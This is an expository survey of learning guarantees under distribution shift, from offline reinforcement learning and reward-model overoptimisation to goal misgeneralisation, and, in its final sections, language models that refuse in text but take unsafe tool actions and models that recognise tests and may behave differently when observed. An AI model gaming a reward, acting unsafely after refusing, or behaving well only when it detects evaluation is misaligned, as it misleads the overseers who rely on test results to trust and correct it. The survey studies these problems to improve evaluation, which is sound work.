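On-policy distillation, a method much like DAgger, is now used to train language models. A smaller model (the student) writes an answer, and a larger one (the teacher) supplies the training target at each point in the student's text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that this addresses the mismatch that arises when a model trains on reference text but then has to continue its own. But training only on the student's text also has a drawback. *CoRD* (2026) compared the two models partway through text written by the teacher.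 Before this training, the student was 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher there than in its own text, and on-policy distillation left most of that gap.

### Learning from a fixed record of actions

Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy from a log of past actions and their results, such as a hospital's treatment records, without trying out any actions. Each entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This approach can help when there is no expert to copy or question.

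The main requirement is coverage, meaning that the log represents the situations a policy would reach. (Conformal prediction uses the same word for the chance that a set contains the truth.) The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max over states and actions of (their frequency under π) / (their frequency in the log)

C(π) is the largest density ratio from the first section, with state–action pairs as the cases, so an estimate's average error under π is at most C(π) times its average error over the log. This ratio can grow quickly with the length of a run. Suppose the logged actions were chosen by flipping a coin between two options, and the best policy needs the right one ten times in a row. The last step of its path is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common under that policy as in the log. For 30 steps, the ratio is over a billion.

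*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) shows how the coefficient enters a guarantee. For S states, runs of T steps and n logged runs, its method has a regret of at most about

√( T³ · S · C(π*) / n )

where π* is the best policy and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. A log with ten times worse coverage must therefore contain ten times as many runs.

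This bound is useless when the number of states is huge, as it is for images or detailed medical records. Ordinary learning avoids that problem by restricting the choice to a small class of rules. With two candidate rules, about 220 labelled cases are enough to estimate both error rates to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many possible inputs there are. The analogue here is a small class of value functions, which predict the total future reward after taking an action in a state. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good coverage and a class containing the correct value function would not be enough.

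Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They construct problems with two actions, a class of only two value functions and a coverage coefficient of at most 16 for every policy. The class contains the correct value function of every policy, not just the best one. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) log entries has large regret on at least one of the problems. With 60 yes-or-no features, S^(1/3) is about a million, ignoring an unspecified constant factor.

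The difficulty comes from over-coverage, which means that the log includes states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations between reachable and unreachable states, so when there are many states, the learner can't work out where actions lead. A second theorem covers logs produced by running policies, which contain no unreachable states. The number of entries needed is still either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the coverage coefficient or the effective length of a run.

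Guarantees that do not depend on the number of states therefore need a further assumption, commonly Bellman completeness. This requires that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. For each state and action, the update adds the immediate reward to the function's value for the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Adding one function to the class can violate this condition and invalidate the guarantee, whereas in ordinary learning a richer class only increases the margin.

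### Pessimism

The requirement that the data cover every policy well is also hard to meet, since a hospital's log will contain few examples of treatments its doctors thought foolish. Pessimism weakens it. The learner calculates a lower confidence bound on each policy's value and picks the policy with the highest bound.

Suppose one treatment cured 6,800 of 10,000 patients and another cured 4 of 5. The second has the higher cure rate, 80% against 68%. But the 95% lower bounds from Hoeffding's inequality are 66.8% for the first treatment and 25.3% for the second, so a pessimistic learner picks the first.

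If all the lower bounds hold, then

value of the chosen policy ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of π* ≥ value of π* − uncertainty about π*

The regret is therefore at most the uncertainty about the best policy. The log need not cover any bad policy, as long as it covers a good one. If it covers only a mediocre policy, the learner is still guaranteed to do about as well as that policy, by the same argument with the mediocre policy in place of π*.

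Pessimism reduces the need for coverage but not the need for a suitable class of value functions. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does not require full coverage but assumes Bellman completeness. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that this assumption can be insufficient. When the logged data cover only some policies, and the class is complete and contains the best policy's value function, learning is possible for linear classes but impossible in general.

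### Coverage in language models

Training a language model further raises a similar question. The base model, trained to predict text, affects which answers later training can learn from, as the log does for a policy learned from logged data. Later training can reinforce a good answer only if the base model produces it often enough for someone to notice it.

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and a checker keeps the best one. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding one is 10% with 100 draws, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by the coverage profile

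Cov_N = probability that a good answer is at least N times rarer under the model than under the source of good answers

They prove that a small Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed with about N draws.

Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy, the average logarithmic loss of its predictions, but this can be misleading. If 1 answer in 10,000 is of a type absent from the training data, and the fitted model gives that type probability zero, the cross-entropy is infinite but the coverage profile is only 0.01%. Cross-entropy over whole answers also tends to grow with their length, while Chen and colleagues prove that coverage need not get worse with length if the class of models contains the true source of the data. In their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes deteriorated during training while the model's divergence from the data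 kept falling, so the model with the lowest cross-entropy was not always the best one for Best-of-N.

A developer can collect new answers from each updated model, unlike a hospital with a fixed log. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that if each batch of answers is large enough, the updated policy covers the target better than the last one, so the next batch is more informative and the next error is smaller.

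### Low reward error and high regret

The discussion so far has assumed that the rewards are correct. For many tasks nobody can specify the reward directly, so developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements and then optimise a policy against it. A reward model that is accurate on its training data can still lead to a very bad policy, because optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

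Suppose a base model gives three kinds of answer, and the reward model is wrong about only one.

| Kind of answer | Share of the base model's answers | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Convincing nonsense | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's average error on the base model's answers is 0.001, but a policy that maximises the reward model's score always writes nonsense. The policy's true reward is 0, compared with an average of 0.50 for the base model, and its regret is 0.9. Its coverage coefficient is 1,000, because it makes the nonsense 1,000 times as common. The density-ratio inequality therefore gives an upper bound of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 on the reward model's average error under this policy, and the actual error is 1.

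Milder optimisation helps at first. These are the average results when the policy draws N answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

| Draws N | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 160 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

With up to about 160 draws, Best-of-N mainly finds more careful answers. With more draws, it increasingly selects nonsense instead. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as common as it was, so the reward model's average error on the selected answers is at most N × 0.001. This bound is 0.01 for 10 draws but rises to 1 for 1,000 draws, which is too large to be useful. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which regret grows in proportion to √N times the reward model's error.

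*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found the same rise and fall in experiments. The experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of people, to provide a true reward for comparison, and trained other reward models on its labels. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, then declined. Penalising that divergence during training did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The setup was synthetic, so the exact curves may not carry over to human judgements.

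Labelling more answers helps only if they are the right answers. In the example, a sample of 500 answers from the base model has a 61% chance of containing no nonsense at all, whereas a single answer from the optimised policy would reveal the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on regret that depends on the reward error on the labelled answers and on a coverage factor, which measures how well those answers represent the policies between the one that training produces and the ideal one. The reward error is bounded if the rewards are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the proposed method tries to keep it small by choosing which answers to label. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound for every learner on problems with limited coverage, so in the worst case a better way of fitting the reward model cannot remove this source of regret.

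### When people respond to the rule

Rules that only make predictions can also change their data if people act on the predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the rule with parameters θ. Two notions of a good rule then come apart:

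- A rule is **performatively stable** if no other rule has a lower expected loss on the distribution D(θ) that it causes. Retraining on the new data would return the same rule.
- A rule is **performatively optimal** if its expected loss on its own D(θ) is the lowest that any rule achieves on the distribution which *that* rule causes.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal rules with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1 equally often, and the rule predicts that an event has probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + bθX, where b measures how strongly the prediction influences the event. Under squared loss, θ is μ/(1 − b) for the stable rule and μ/(1 − 2b) for the optimal rule. The table uses μ = b = 0.2.

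| Rule | θ | Predicted chance when X = +1 | Actual chance with the rule in use | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if predictions had no effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable rule's predictions are accurate, while the optimal rule's are exaggerated but have a lower loss because the exaggeration makes the event easier to predict. If the event is a loan default, the bank gets the lowest loss by pushing some customers further towards default. A low performative loss is therefore not evidence that a rule is good for the people whose outcomes it predicts.

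Retraining repeatedly on the latest data takes θ from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable rule if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution changes only slightly when the parameters change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that other procedures also lead to stability if their total shortfall from the best fixed rule in hindsight grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

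### PAC guarantees for performative rules

These results assume that designers can deploy a rule, watch what happens and adjust it. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies what a learner can guarantee before the first deployment, using only data that the rule hasn't yet influenced. The learner has to know how people will respond to the rule, but need not know the distribution of cases.

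Their main model covers yes-or-no labels. If p is the original chance of a "yes" for some input, the chance becomes a₁p + a₂ when the rule predicts "yes" and a₃p + a₄ when it predicts "no". The error after deployment is then

(1 − a₂)·Pr(predict yes) − a₁·Pr(yes, predict yes) + a₃·Pr(yes, predict no) + a₄·Pr(predict no)

All four probabilities refer to the original distribution, so the learner can estimate them from the training data. The proof then works much as it does without a shift. Kirev and colleagues conclude that every PAC-learnable class remains learnable under this kind of response.

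Suppose a pessimistic prognosis makes a patient's disease more likely to progress. A rule predicts progression for 30% of patients, of whom two-thirds would have got worse anyway, and misses another 5% of all patients who get worse. Without any effect from the prognosis, its error is 10% + 5% = 15%. If the prognosis harms half of the patients who receive it and would otherwise have recovered, the error falls to 10%, because the rule has made 5% of all patients worse. If the prognosis harmed more than about 92% of such patients, predicting progression for everyone would have a lower error than this rule. Similarly, in Kirev and colleagues' experiments, when the simulated response was strong, their method reached accuracies of up to 100% by predicting a label that the prediction itself made certain.

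The theorem assumes that the response is known. Suppose instead that the learner is given only an interval for each of the four constants, and that the lengths of the intervals add up to ω. Then for any learner there is a problem on which, with probability at least one half, its error exceeds the best achievable by at least ω/4. With ω = 0.2, this lower bound is 5 percentage points, and more training data can't reduce it. As with λ in the bounds for ordinary shift, the missing information is about deployment and has to come from a source other than the training data.

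Kirev and colleagues also cover responses that change the inputs. They require that the new distribution be nowhere more than M times as dense as the old one, and that the ratio of the two densities depend on the rule only through its prediction for each case. The sampling margin grows in proportion to M. They added the second requirement in a later version of the paper, after a reviewer found a mistake in the proof.

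In one simulation, retraining alternated between two rules, even though the learner knew the response exactly. The constants were a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.48 and a₄ = 0.52. For a case with an original chance of 60%, predicting "yes" lowers the chance to 48%, so the retrained rule predicts "no". That raises the chance to 81%, so the next rule predicts "yes" again. Minimising the error formula directly avoids the cycle because it accounts for each rule's effect before choosing one.

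Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider responses to predictions that may differ between the sample and the wider population. For example, an app's developers may see how existing users react to its predictions but not how future users will. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite, so the sample error is low and the deployment error is high. Their bounds limit how far each distribution can move in transport distance. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, since the stronger the response, the less can be learned about the population from the data.

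## Trained agents and language models outside their training conditions

The reward models in the last section failed because their scores were wrong for some answers. An agent can also fail after training on a reward that was right in every training case, because more than one goal can earn that reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game.

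### A coin that moves

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

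In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

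Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Their definition requires that the policy earns little reward in the new environment and that its behaviour there looks more like pursuing a goal than following a fixed set of reflexes. To test the second condition, they compare how probable the policy's path is under two models. The first averages over possible goals, assuming that the policy is likely to step efficiently towards whichever goal it has. The second averages over simple tables that assign an action to whatever is directly ahead. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

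An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck. A bound on the success rate does not capture this difference, because both agents fail to reach the coin.

In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. In a third experiment, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest.

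### Why a training bound cannot separate the two goals

Getting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward in every CoinRun training level. Suppose two policies pursue these goals with equal skill, and each level counts as one case, as in PAC-Bayes control. The policies then have the same success rate on the training levels. With 1,000 candidate policies and 100,000 levels, the finite-class margin is 0.7 percentage points for both. Both guarantees are correct, because both policies would do well in new levels of the same kind.

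A PAC-Bayes bound could favour one of the policies only if the prior distribution, chosen before training, already favoured it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the problem "goal-environment ambiguity", meaning that two goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Worlds 1 and 2 in the 200-point example are ambiguous in the same way.

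Adding a few different levels to training can resolve the ambiguity between pursuing the coin and running right. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. If an agent that runs right misses the coin as often as Armstrong and colleagues' script did, it fails about 890 of the 2,000 levels with random coins, which lowers its overall success rate by 0.9 percentage points. That difference was apparently enough for the agent to learn to favour the coin. The formal guarantee is still weak because levels with random coins are 50 times as common in deployment as in training, so a training failure rate of 1% guarantees only that the deployment failure rate is at most 50%.

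*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level, although training had never put one outside that section. Density ratios can't explain this success, since the new coin positions did not overlap with those in training. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was originally always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as a guide.

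Armstrong and colleagues kept the original training levels but added information from deployment. Their method collected images, but no rewards, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and constructed two candidate reward functions. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Because the method is proprietary and Armstrong and colleagues were promoting it, independent replication would be useful. In principle, though, one bit of information about deployment can identify the intended reward function, which no number of the original levels could do.

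The same kind of failure occurs in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "A", and the models learned to choose by position. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes from the sequence of training stages. It tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 changed environments each.

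### Prompts from unfamiliar users

Developers often train language models on prompts from past users, and future users may write different ones. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts and the answers from OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another.

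Seegmiller and Preum compare the model being tested with a reference model, which they call the oracle. The oracle starts from the same base model but is trained on other prompts from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judges which model gives the better answer. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle wins, not an error rate. The table shows averages over the three base models. MAUVE measures how similar two sets of texts are, and random samples of WildChat prompts score 0.96 against each other.

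| What changes | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Reference model wins | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Time made little difference, partly because the experiment trained the reference model on all the months up to the test month, so it shared much of its data source with the older model. The models lost almost every decided comparison on prompts from other user groups and regions. Differences in data quality between groups can't explain these losses, because every pair of groups was tested in both directions, and an advantage in one direction would be a disadvantage in the other.

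The results are still hard to interpret. By MAUVE, user groups differed less than time periods but had twice the loss rate, while regions differed far more than user groups and had about the same loss rate, so the measured distance is a poor guide to the loss across these kinds of shift. The lopsided wins also depend on a single automated judge, and Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that such judges have limitations. The study is good evidence that small models benefit from training on their own users' prompts, but it doesn't show how often the models' answers would be unacceptable.

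### Agents on hidden tasks and new disciplines

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Teams could change how the agent planned its work in one track and how it executed a plan in the other. Every entry used the same language model. Teams received public scores on 11 scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with new classes of equipment.

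| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation between public and hidden rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The public ranking predicted the hidden ranking fairly well for planning but not for execution. With only 13 entries, though, the execution correlation is very uncertain. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, put its 95% interval at roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and call the result "suggestive only".

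The scores are also noisy. With 11 scenarios, each scenario is worth 9 points, and an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 15 points. The public leader in execution fell from 72.7 to 45.5, or from 8 scenarios to 5, and differences of this size can occur without any shift. Selection may also explain part of the fall in average planning scores. Each team could make up to 50 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high, a problem the union bound corrects for. The contest therefore shows that a small public test can rank agents badly, but it can't show how much of the change the new equipment caused.

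By contrast, agents did almost as well on CORE-Bench OOD as on the original CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the computations in research papers from the papers' code and data. The original benchmark covers computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The new one has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, which differed in model and settings, averaged about 94% on the corrected original and 91% on the new benchmark. Two of them solved every new task.

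This is good evidence that strong agents' performance doesn't collapse when the discipline changes, but 19 tasks are too few to establish high reliability, since the 95% interval for a perfect score runs from 83% to 100%. Nadgir and colleagues also removed five tasks in which they found errors while examining the agents' failures. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but a search that starts from failures can miss errors that helped the agents. The type of task stayed the same, so the shift was milder than many that an agent would meet in use.

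The studies of prompts and research code are compatible because they measured performance differently. Seegmiller and Preum's models did worse than models trained on the right users, while Nadgir and colleagues measured success on tasks with definite answers. An agent could solve 95% of such tasks and still lose most comparisons with a specialised agent.

### From refusing in text to refusing to act

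Developers often train language models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, then deploy them as agents that can send money or change records. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls. Across the six models, 219 such cases remained even when the instructions stressed safety.

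Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a model that refuses a request in chat still acts unsafely when it has tools. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without access to tools, and used fixed rules to detect unsafe actions, such as a wire transfer without the required approval. The third column below counts only requests that the model had refused in chat. The last column gives the same measure when the instructions include safety reminders.

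| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | Same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low rate is misleading, because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so the lowest figures in the last column are close to the false-alarm rate. The versions with tools mentioned specific tools by name, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. The study can't fully separate the two effects.

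Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' internal activations, where earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction. The signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

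There is evidence that training on text can carry over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on written refusals and found that harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, while the tested behaviour on harmless requests was preserved. In a smaller Llama model, the same training also reduced harmless calls. This pilot, which used one random seed per model, suggests that a gap between behaviour in text and in tool calls isn't inevitable, but a developer would have to measure it for each model.

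### What a clean test record proves

Testing an agent's actions directly avoids having to infer them from its text. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is below 5% whenever p exceeds about 0.03%, so a developer who sees no failures can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate on the test distribution is at most about 0.03%. For n tests without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 1.2% for the same 10,000 tests, because it allows for the larger variance of failure rates near 50%.

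A rate of 0.03% still allows 3,000 failures in ten million uses. To bring the expected number below one, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. Even the figure of 3,000 depends on several conditions:

- **The tests are independent.** If the 10,000 prompts are variations on 100 templates, and all variations of a template succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 100 tests. The limit is then 3%, or about 300,000 failures.
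- **The developer didn't search for a version that passes.** If the developer tested 20 versions and released one with no failures, the union bound doubles the limit to 0.06%.
- **Uses resemble tests.** If some harmful kind of request is six times as common in use as in the tests, the limit rises to 0.18%. If 1% of uses are of a kind that the tests never include, all of those could fail, which would add 100,000 failures.

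These limits treat the model's behaviour as a fixed function of the case, and they require tests and uses to come from the same distribution. They don't separately require the model to be unaware that it is being tested, because it can tell tests from uses only if their distributions differ.

### Tests that a model can recognise

As in the earlier bounds, the error rates of any classifier that separates tests from uses give a lower limit on the total variation distance between them. The model itself can be this classifier. If it classifies every test and every use correctly, the distance is 1 and the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is 100%, however many tests the model has passed. A model that behaved well only in tests would have the same test results as one that always behaved well.

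In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed model families did best. An AUC of A implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), so the lowest and highest AUCs imply distances of at least 0.31 and 0.53 between the two sets of transcripts.

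The scores depend on the transcripts chosen. The tests included many short questions, while the real uses included many coding sessions, so more realistic tests might be harder to recognise. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, which does not establish whether a model would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. A model's internal activations may still differ between tests and deployment when its output does not mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could use these activations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

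Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested can reduce a model's covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found smaller effects. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the "compliance gap", the difference in a model's compliance with requests when it appears to be observed and when it does not, and found that it exceeded 1% in only 5 of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that spoken awareness of a test had a limited effect on behaviour. These results are a good reason not to assume that every model that recognises tests exploits them. However, a gap of up to 1% is still large for certification, since it could be more than 30 times the 0.03% limit from 10,000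 clean tests.

A clean test record still limits a model's possible failure rate in deployment if the model recognises tests imperfectly, but the guarantee weakens as recognition improves. Suppose a model classifies 85% of tests and 85% of uses correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.85, and its failure rate depends only on its own classification. It classifies 15% of tests as uses, so the tests would still reveal some of its failures. Cases classified as uses are 5.7 times as common in deployment as in the tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate in deployment rises from 0.03% to 0.17%, or 17,000 failures in ten million uses. With 99% accuracy, the ratio is 99 and the limit is 3%, or about 300,000 failures.

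### Tests drawn from real use

Developers can look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested, and can make their tests more realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. This comparison can expose an unrealistic test, but the report acknowledges that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

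A more direct approach is to build the tests from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method by Williams and colleagues (2025) that removes the last answer from a conversation and has the new model write a replacement. If the conversations are a random sample of future ones, there is no shift in the inputs, and they contain nothing that would let the model distinguish the test from real use. The zero-failure bound then applies to single answers.

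However, past conversations contain answers from older models, and these carry signs of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tested rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use than transcripts by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and replacing up to nine of the most recent messages didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested. This reduces the mismatch but requires a developer to have suitable data before release.

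Agents are harder to test by replaying recorded conversations, because once a new agent takes a different action from the old one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. The developer then has to simulate the rest, and the agent may recognise the simulation, or the simulation may be wrong. Running the agent on live tasks avoids both problems, but any failures then happen in real use.
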